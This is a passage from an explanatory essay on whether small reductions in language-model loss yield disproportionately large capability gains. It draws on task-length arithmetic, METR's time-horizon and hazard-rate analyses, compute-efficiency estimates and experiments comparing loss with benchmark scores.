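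One of Millidge's explanations is the rate claim itself. Humans may be at a point on the curve where a tiny reduction in loss makes a great many more tasks solvable. If the number of solvable tasks grew fast enough to cancel the diminishing returns in the scaling law, it would rise in direct proportion to brain size. Millidge also considers three alternatives:

- The differences may be small in absolute terms and look large because intelligence tests leave out the countless tasks that nearly everyone can do, and those that nobody can.
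- Harmful mutations may make neural signals noisier, which would damage long chains of thought more than it damages recognizing an object.
- People's brains may be wired differently enough to follow different scaling laws.

Millidge favors an explanation that combines the rate claim and the mutations, with a small contribution from the choice of tests. The comparison is weak evidence for the rate claim because people differ in many ways besides brain size. One commenter on the essay compared human brains to training runs in which every setting is slightly randomized and some chips multiply incorrectly. Another argued that motivation matters, since a child who enjoys mathematics will practice it for years and so receive different training data.

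The argument also assumes that people differ little in loss, which nobody has shown. Cover and King's bettors differed widely in how well they predicted text, although some of the spread may reflect betting skill. Achievement is also an awkward scale, because a small lead can bring most of the reward. A sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second takes the gold medal, and a scientist who publishes a month before a rival may get nearly all the credit.

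## How small error reductions add up over long tasks, and what they cost

The strongest mechanism for disproportionate gains applies when capability means the length of task a model can finish. A long task has many steps, and one mistake can ruin the whole task. As the chance of a mistake at each step approaches zero, the length of task a model can usually complete grows without limit.

### Equal cuts in error, growing gains in length

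Suppose a model fails at each step with probability e, its failures are independent, and any failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n, the same expression that governs all-or-nothing scoring. Fixing the success rate at one half and solving for the length gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e.

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the model completes a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 0.5 percent, it can complete a task of about 138 steps half the time, and at 0.1 percent, about 693 steps.

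| Error per step | Task length completed half the time | Steps gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 69 | |
| 0.8% | 86 | 17 |
| 0.6% | 115 | 29 |
| 0.4% | 173 | 58 |
| 0.2% | 346 | 173 |

The last cut adds ten times as many steps as the first. If the error per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, the rate claim would be true for task length by arithmetic alone. As with all-or-nothing scoring, this does not support the depth claim, because the model only becomes more reliable.

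People have also used the formula to argue that language models have no future, because long answers almost always go wrong if errors compound at every step. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to show that small gains in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. For the task length a model can complete half the time to double four times, from 1 step to 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and then 96 percent. A test of single steps would show progress slowing down, even though the task length doubles each time.

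### An experiment with long sums

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep carrying out a plan, separately from whether they could devise one. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

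The researchers tested seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. Larger models kept a perfect record for much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although no family had more than four sizes to compare.

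This supports the mechanism only in part. Testing only the first step would have missed most of the difference between the models, as the formula implies. But Sinha and colleagues varied model size and did not report loss, so the experiment can't show how many turns a model gains per nat of loss reduction.

The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues found one cause by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When they filled it with correct answers, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

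Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have the problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because the training rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that their input leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn from scratch.

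Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. The table shows the longest sums that reasoning models got right at least 80 percent of the time, and the error rate each length would imply if mistakes were independent.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
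| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

GPT-5 completed sums five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet did, and a difference of 0.04 percentage points in the error rate per step is enough to explain that. Few tests have enough questions to detect such a small difference directly. The error rates are only illustrative, because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of one at a time. Sinha and colleagues caution that success at these sums is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and often several good plans.

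### When mistakes are not independent

On a real task, an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it. If it catches a share c of its mistakes in time, the length becomes 0.69/(e(1 − c)). With an error rate of 1 percent, catching 90 percent of mistakes extends the task from 69 steps to about 690, even though the model still makes mistakes at the same rate. Better error correction seems to be part of how agents have improved. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined 63 failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions.

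Missing skills have the opposite effect. Suppose 40 percent of tasks contain a step that the model cannot do at all. Its success rate is then at most 60 percent. If it has an error rate of 1 percent on the other steps, the task length at which it succeeds half the time drops from 69 steps to 18. If more than half of tasks contain an impossible step, the model cannot succeed half the time at any length, however low its error rate on the other steps.

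METR's tests of AI agents allow a check on realistic work. The original set had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and METR measured each task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however much it has already completed. Its 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, so the agent has a one-in-four chance of completing a task twice that long.

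Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, users who need reliability can give the model only much shorter tasks.

| Required success rate | Fraction of the half-life | Predicted task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 59 minutes |
| 80% | About 1/3 | 19 minutes |
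| 90% | About 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 5 seconds |

METR's estimate at 80 percent was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across models, METR found that the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, while a constant hazard predicts a factor of about three. The people who did the tasks didn't fit a constant hazard either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 0.4 percent success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

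In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard. A more flexible curve had fitted METR's data better. It gives the chance of getting through t minutes as

exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fits gave about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises its success rate on ten-hour tasks from 0.1 to 6 percent, but lowers it on six-minute tasks from 93 to 84 percent. At high reliability, almost nothing is certain. METR's usual curve fits slightly better still, and its 99 percent horizon is 20 times as long.

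A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they go. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes, with a constant hazard within each task. Nearly all the runs that get past the first hour are on the easier tasks, so the average hazard seems to fall. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

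Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as the task goes on. If each task has its own constant hazard, and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, the chance that two runs at a ten-minute task both succeed equals the chance that one run at a 20-minute task succeeds. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, both runs succeeded more often than a constant hazard predicts, which suggests that the hazard rises. The newer release gave a similar result in most analyses, but not when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore tentative, and the pattern may instead arise because longer tasks are harder per minute.

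The size of the effect depends on whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If the hazard halves throughout every task, the 50 percent horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), where k describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. That factor is 3.2 for k = 0.6 and exactly 2 for a constant hazard. Zhao's median estimates for the leading models imply a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. But for any positive k, each equal cut in the hazard adds more minutes than the one before, so the rate claim for task length holds whichever estimate of k is right, though k affects how strongly it holds.

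### From loss on text to mistakes on a task

The error in these formulas is the chance of failing at a step of a task, not the average loss on text. The two coincide in one artificial case, where a model predicts text perfectly except that at every token it gives 1 percent of the probability to something that would ruin the result. Its reducible loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and it has an even chance of writing about 69 tokens without a ruinous error. That length is exactly ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the reducible loss.

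The same reducible loss of 0.01 nats can also be harmless. If two words are equally common and equally good in some position, a model that gives them probabilities of 57 and 43 percent has that loss, but it never makes a mistake there because either word is fine. Correcting the probabilities would not help it finish longer tasks.

A model can also become more confident in the right answer without acting differently. If it gives the right digit a probability of 60 percent and always writes the most likely digit, it is always right. Raising that probability to 90 percent lowers the loss on that digit by 0.41 nats but prevents no errors.

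Suppose instead that a task's decisive tokens make up one in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, and that the model has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. Raising that chance to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task the model can complete, but lowers its average loss by only about half a millionth of a nat. Depending on which predictions improve, the same fall in loss can therefore increase task length a lot or a little, and task length can also grow with no fall in loss at all.

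### How much text gives a model away

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way around this problem that needs no list of steps. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, they asked how much text an expert judge would have to read to tell a model's work from a person's. Their method, known as the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is competent if its work is indistinguishable from a person's. As *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) explains the idea, if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a software project, then the AI can program.

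The calculation treats reading as the gradual collection of evidence. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities P and the model's probabilities Q, and who starts out undecided. For each token of human text, the judge's log-odds that a person wrote it rise on average by KL(P‖Q), the divergence between the two. To be 90 percent sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.2 nats of evidence. The length of text needed is therefore roughly

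2.2 × slowdown / KL(P‖Q).

The slowdown is 1 for an ideal judge and higher for a human expert, who misses much of the evidence. If the fitted entropy floor is the true entropy, the divergence equals the reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss doubles the length. The table shows the results for the Chinchilla fit, assuming a slowdown of 50 for a human judge.

| Compute | Reducible loss (nats) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a human judge |
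|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget | 0.224 | 10 | 490 |
| 10 times | 0.157 | 14 | 700 |
| 100 times | 0.110 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 times | 0.077 | 29 | 1,430 |

This links loss directly to something like task length, and the gain per nat increases as loss approaches its floor. But the link depends on several doubtful inputs.

Nobody had measured the slowdown, so Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure of its source. In the meantime, they estimated the slowdown, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 289. They also had to guess the length at which a model would transform the economy, and gave a range of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens. Compute depends so steeply on length that going from the low estimate of the slowdown to the high one cuts the required compute by a factor of billions.

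The assumption about the floor is even weaker. If the constant in the scaling law includes loss that no model of this type can remove, as the hash example suggested, then the divergence never reaches zero. With 0.1 nats of unremovable error, an ideal judge could identify the model after about 22 tokens, however much compute its developer used. The calculation also assumes that the average evidence per token stays the same throughout a text, but in a program, a line that deletes the user's files can follow thousands of good lines.

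A high slowdown can also make a model look better than it is. If the judge overlooks a subtle bug, the model passes for a human programmer for longer, but the program still fails. A model that perfectly imitates average web text would also show only average competence, so the human text has to come from experts at the task.

Even if all the inputs were right, the result would be an upper limit on the compute required, because a model may become very useful long before its text could fool an expert. Similarly, a program can play Go far better than any person and still be easy to recognize by its moves. Barnett says in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that competence does not imply indistinguishability. The method therefore can't show when a given gain in capability will arrive.

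### What a longer task costs in compute

A gain that is large per unit of loss may still take a lot of compute. Suppose the error per step starts at 1 percent and falls as compute to the power −0.15, as the reducible loss does in the Chinchilla fit. Task length then grows as compute to the power 0.15, so doubling it takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much compute. The table gives compute in multiples of the starting amount.

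| Compute | Error per step | Task length | Steps gained per 0.1 points of error | Steps gained per unit of compute added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 69 | | |
| 10 | 0.71% | 98 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 138 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.35% | 195 | 39 | 0.06 |

From each row to the next, the gain in task length from a given cut in error doubles, while the gain per unit of compute falls by a factor of seven. The rate claim can therefore be true for task length even as additional compute yields less.

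Ord describes a similar tension in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), where he points out that AI's improvement since 2019 has been impressive over time but poor relative to the resources spent. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. With the exponent in the table, a 70-fold increase would lengthen tasks by a factor of only 1.9.

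In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that each halving of the *remaining* error takes a million times the compute. But the 2020 formula behind that figure has no entropy floor, so the whole loss counts as error that a better model could remove. On the Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes nearly 90 times the compute, and no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because the result would be below the floor. Ord also takes the bend in the Chinchilla curve as a sign of still worse scaling, but a floor bends the curve of total loss even when the reducible loss follows a perfect power law. His broader conclusion holds with either number, since 90 times the compute per halving is also a steep increase.

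Ord's answer to the paradox is that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures. If a system could do more than half of all human work, a company might profit from spending thousands of times as much on it as on any earlier experiment. But if doubling the task length takes 100 times the compute, as in the calculation above, the return on compute rises only if the doubling also makes the model more than 100 times as valuable. At a constant hourly wage, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth only twice as much. Value could jump by far more at certain thresholds, for example when a model can finish a whole project without anyone checking each stage, but it is harder to see how it could rise a hundredfold at every doubling.

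### Getting more from the same compute

Developers can also lower the loss by using compute more efficiently, through better network designs, training methods and data. Ord replies that this progress reduces the compute needed without changing the shape of the curve. If doubling the task length takes 100 times the compute this year, it will still take 100 times the compute next year, but from a lower starting point.

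How much the price falls each year is uncertain, and the estimates in the table differ. The last column shows how long better methods alone would take to provide the hundredfold gain needed, under the assumptions above, to double the task length.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 7.3 years |
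| Earlier standard estimate, pretraining | 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | Recent frontier models | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

The lowest figure, 1.9 a year, comes from an experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with published recipes and text collections from different years, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7, or about 44 together. Epoch AI obtained its figure of 6 by comparing the growth in frontier models' capability with the amount of compute developers used to train them. Ho and colleagues also found rates that were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

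The highest figure appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls, and it includes post-training. The estimate is sensitive to models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their capability. Later models could match them with much less compute while improving little on the most efficient models that already existed.

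Small experiments may also miss improvements that matter only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the invented example of a network design that saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Patel and Han similarly think the main value of better models was making very large training runs possible.

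Such improvements qualify Ord's reply because they reduce both the compute needed and how quickly that amount grows with task length. If the saving in Davidson's example grows steadily with scale, the exponent rises from 0.15 to about 0.167, and doubling the task length takes 64 times the compute instead of 100. The returns on compute still diminish steeply.

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labor to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. Under that model, doubling research compute alone makes progress only 37 percent faster. A full estimate of the resources needed to reduce loss would have to include these experiments as well as the final training run.

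Efficiency has nonetheless become a large part of recent progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer as the source for the claim that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4. If task length grows as compute to the power of 0.15, five times the compute would lengthen tasks by only 27 percent.

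Task length has grown faster than the simple calculation predicts, even when efficiency gains are included. Ord cites estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold, and task length doubles in about a year and a half. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, the highest estimate, doubling still takes about ten months. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled every seven months. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster with compute than the loss on text does, or much of the growth came from other improvements, such as agents learning to recover from mistakes.

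The timing favors the second explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability. On three of them, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers.

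## Experiments that compare loss with task performance

Several research teams have measured both the loss and the test scores of the same models and plotted one against the other. If a given reduction in loss raises test scores more when the loss is already low, the curves should steepen as the loss falls. A few do over part of their range, but most are close to straight lines and some flatten. The only models in these experiments known to be close to the entropy floor, the lowest possible loss, were trained to predict small images or artificial languages, and some of their improvement came without any fall in loss.

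### The last few bits of an image

The best-known evidence that late reductions in loss are valuable comes from a 2020 study of image models. Henighan and colleagues trained networks to predict 32-by-32-pixel photographs one color value at a time, much as a language model predicts text one token at a time. They then replaced each network's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole network to recognize objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

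Above about 10 million parameters, the image models' prediction loss was leveling off, but their classification error kept falling as a power law in model size. Henighan and colleagues concluded that much of the information about what a picture shows lies in the "last few bits" of loss, close to its lower limit.

Their fitted formula gives a loss of 2.20 + (63/N)^0.13 nats per color value for a network with N parameters. The second term is the part of the loss that was left to learn. Each image has 3,072 color values.

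| Parameters | Total loss per color value | Reducible loss per color value | Reducible loss per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.58 | 0.38 | 1,180 |
| 1 million | 2.48 | 0.28 | 870 |
| 10 million | 2.41 | 0.21 | 650 |
| 100 million | 2.36 | 0.16 | 480 |

Identifying which of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object an image shows takes at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, nats of information. The largest network in the table still had about 70 times that much to learn about each image, and this could easily include information about objects.

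This doesn't establish, even for images, that the improvement per nat grows as the loss approaches its floor. Suppose the classification error falls with model size N as N^−b. Since the reducible loss falls as N^−0.13, the error is proportional to the reducible loss raised to the power b/0.13. The improvement per nat then grows only if b is below 0.13. If b is above 0.13, it shrinks, although the error still follows a smooth power law in N.

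Henighan and colleagues offer a second interpretation, that first learning to predict images protects a network from overfitting when it later learns to classify them. They could not run the same test on text because they could not estimate the floor for it.

### Equal loss, equal scores

In the same paper, networks of different sizes learned to solve mathematics problems that a program had generated. Networks with the same training loss did about equally well, even on problems harder than any they had trained on.

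*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared language models' loss with their performance on tasks. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They tested each copy on 12 sets of questions. They also trained 28 smaller models, of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same design, tokenizer and mix of training text.

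When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute, models of different sizes followed different curves on most tests, but the curves merged when they plotted scores against loss instead. A small model trained for a long time scored the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal. Published results for two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, mostly fit this pattern, except that the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first tenth of its training.

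On eight of the 12 tests, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, the correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99, where −1 means a perfect straight line. A given fall in loss therefore raised the score by roughly the same number of points whether loss was high or low.

The other four tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. Models did no better than guessing on these tests until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then their scores rose gradually. The 28 smaller models scored close to the guessing level on all four.

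Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, improved earlier, but only scores below 0.75 indicate knowledge. A model that always answers A with complete confidence scores 1.5, and one that gives each of four options 25 percent scores 0.75, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

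### Whether the threshold is near the floor

A threshold at 2.2 nats gives little evidence about what happens near the floor. The 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed it in a training run of about 2.7 × 10²² operations, less than a twentieth of Chinchilla's. The Chinchilla fit, which comes from different text, puts a loss of 2.2 about 0.5 nats above the floor, more than twice as far above it as Chinchilla's loss. Harder tests may have thresholds at lower losses, although Du and colleagues caution that larger models may not bring any new thresholds.

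The MMLU threshold may also partly reflect the format of the test. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) points out that a high MMLU score requires both knowledge and the ability to answer in the required format, and attributes the sudden jumps to the format. Results in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. Falcon-7B scored 27.7 percent on MMLU in the usual format, barely better than guessing. When the researchers left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, it scored 41.9 percent. The model had knowledge that the usual format did not reveal, and measuring the probability of the right letter would not reveal it either.

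The threshold on GSM8K needs another explanation because the test is not multiple-choice. A model has to write out several steps and reach the exact answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could hide early progress. Du and colleagues did not check this with their continuous measures, which they applied only to the two multiple-choice exams.

A single training run can also make a threshold look sharper than it is. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers reset the last layers of two small models and retrained them on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times per mixture. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, runs near the threshold split into successful and failed groups. The chance of success rose smoothly with scale, so a sudden jump between single runs at two scales can be partly luck.

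Some thresholds seem to be real. The survey describes experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. If the share of biographies was too low, the models learned almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure. But the ability that appeared late was memorizing facts, so these experiments are not evidence for the depth claim.

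Another experiment shows that an ability can appear late in training without being intellectually deep. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small network on interleaved sequences of numerical measurements, each with its own rule and label. When a sequence resumed after an interruption, the network had to use the label to predict the first value. For later values, it could identify the sequence from the preceding numbers. It learned to predict the later values well before it learned to use the label, although looking up a label seems easier to a person. Similarly, on a translation task, the language model OLMo could continue an answer before it could reliably begin one.

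### Comparing models from different developers

While Du and colleagues compared models trained on the same text, Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models from many developers, with different tokenizers, designs and training data. They collected the newest web pages, Python code and mathematics papers they could find, to avoid text the models had already seen, and measured each model's loss on this text in bits per character. They then compared the losses with average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

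In each area, task performance rose almost linearly as loss fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. Loss predicted performance much less accurately when the text did not match the ability being tested, such as when loss on code was used to predict general knowledge or loss on web pages to predict mathematics.

A nearly straight line is evidence against accelerating gains in the range tested, but a curved relationship can also produce a high correlation. Huang and colleagues' published results for each model allow a rough check for a curve. The table divides the models in each area into three groups of similar size by loss and shows the points gained per 0.01-bit reduction in loss between the group averages. The mathematics row excludes the Qwen models, as Huang and colleagues did, because those models may have been trained on the test questions.

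| Area | From high to middle loss | From middle to low loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Coding | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 1.9 | 3.8 |

As loss falls, the gain in score per bit of loss reduction stays constant for knowledge, falls for coding and doubles for mathematics. The low-loss group in mathematics includes some specialist models, but they do not explain all of the increase. Among the general-purpose Llama 2 models, mathematics scores rose by 1.6 points per 0.01-bit reduction in loss between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and by 3.3 points between 13 and 70 billion. In the older Llama 1 family, the gain in knowledge scores fell from 2.4 points to 1.5 and then 1.0 over three steps in model size.

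These figures are noisy. Drawing a new sample of web text typically changed a model's loss by about 0.002 bits, and rewording a prompt can change a score by several points. The acceleration in mathematics could also come from the scoring, because at least two of the four tests require an exact answer after several steps of reasoning.

A straight line may also not continue all the way to the lowest achievable loss. Extending the line for knowledge gives a score of 100 percent at about 0.29 bits per character. If the lowest achievable loss on this web text is higher than that, then either the line steepens at some point or a perfect predictor of web pages would still fail some of the questions. The second is possible because web pages contain many wrong answers.

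Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on the web pages that Huang and colleagues used. The lowest they measured was 0.527 bits per character, from the largest Llama 2 model. That is already below Chinchilla's fitted minimum of about 0.65 bits per byte, which comes from different text.

### A curve instead of a line

A 2025 follow-up study by Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found that programming ability improves at an accelerating rate as loss falls. The team first evaluated newer programming models on the three Python tests that Huang and colleagues had used, and found no clear relationship between loss and score. They suspected that the tests were too narrow and that some models lost points for badly formatted answers.

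They therefore tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on a wider range of tasks, including repairing, explaining and predicting the behavior of programs in several languages. They measured each model's loss on 17 million characters of recent code. They also gave each model brief extra training on 4,995 examples to teach it the answer format. StarCoder2-3B left 136 answers empty on one test before this training and one after it.

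With these changes, the logarithm of the average score fell on a nearly straight line against the loss, with a correlation of −0.956. In symbols,

score = A × e^(−kL),

where L is the loss in bits per character and A and k are constants. Each equal cut in loss multiplies the score by the same factor, so a model with a higher score gains more points from it. This supports the rate claim for raw scores. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers saw a straight line because they had looked only at the end of the curve, where it is hard to tell from one.

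The evidence that a curve fits better than a line is weaker than it looks. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one, but these are not directly comparable if one is in logarithms of scores and the other in scores. The relationship between loss and scores was also weaker on individual kinds of task than on the average. Huang and colleagues found the opposite curve in their coding results, with smaller gains at lower loss, and an exponential rise cannot continue once scores approach 100 percent.

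### Equal loss, different abilities

The experiments described so far rely on loss being a good summary of what a model has learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that loss can be a poor summary when it is near its minimum possible value. They generated text from artificial sources whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew this minimum exactly. They then trained models to fill in hidden words, and continued until the loss had almost reached that minimum.

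The researchers tested what a model had learned by training a simple classifier to read facts about a sentence's hidden grammatical structure from the model's internal representations. The table compares two networks of 235 million parameters with a lookup table, an artificial model whose internal representation is just the list of correct probabilities. The lowest possible loss is 3.196 nats.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
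|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm performance on the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy. The grammatical structure was hard to extract from its representations. At almost the same loss, larger models were up to 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones on the three kinds of artificial text. Accuracy also kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

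Liu and colleagues' explanation is that when many settings of a network's parameters give the same loss, random variation between batches of text gradually moves the parameters toward *flat* solutions, where small changes barely affect the loss. Flatter models did better on the tasks, and larger networks have flatter solutions available.

Du and colleagues reply that this finding applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, and that current language models are far from it. They also point out that they tested models with prompts alone, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a classifier or the model itself for each task. This is a reasonable defense of loss as a guide to today's models. But the claim that small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains is about models near the lowest possible loss, where Liu and colleagues found that loss is no longer enough to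 predict task performance.

Their result also offers another explanation for the image experiment. If larger networks learn more useful representations at equal loss, the larger image networks may have classified better because of their size rather than because of what they learned from the last few bits. Dividing the gain in capability by the small fall in loss would then make those bits look more valuable than they are.

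Changing the training data can separate loss from ability much further from the floor. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) compared existing models that were trained further on a new language, with or without some English in the data. Their perplexity curves were almost the same, but the score on downstream tasks jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 with English and never rose similarly without it. The models trained without English lost some of their earlier abilities at the start of the new training and never fully recovered them, though this was not visible in their perplexity curves.

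*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this line of research and concludes that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities as long as their pretraining data is the same. It reports that this holds across changes in model size, design, training settings and tokenizer. The language experiment fits this rule because the two groups of models had different data. The artificial languages are an exception, since models trained on the same data still differed. The claim about tokenizers is also hard to reconcile with Schaeffer and Koyejo's comparison of 85 tokenizers, in which bits per byte explained little of the variation in mathematics scores.

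### Accuracy and confidence

A model can also have lower loss than another but get fewer of the same answers right, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a more confident model has lower perplexity than its rival only if it is also sufficiently more accurate.

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still have a higher loss. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A is right 80 percent of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80 percent, so its average loss is 0.50 nats. Model B is right 85 percent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99 percent. Each mistake adds a loss of 4.6 nats, which brings its average to 0.70. At that level of confidence, Model B would have to be right more than 89 percent of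 the time to match Model A's loss.

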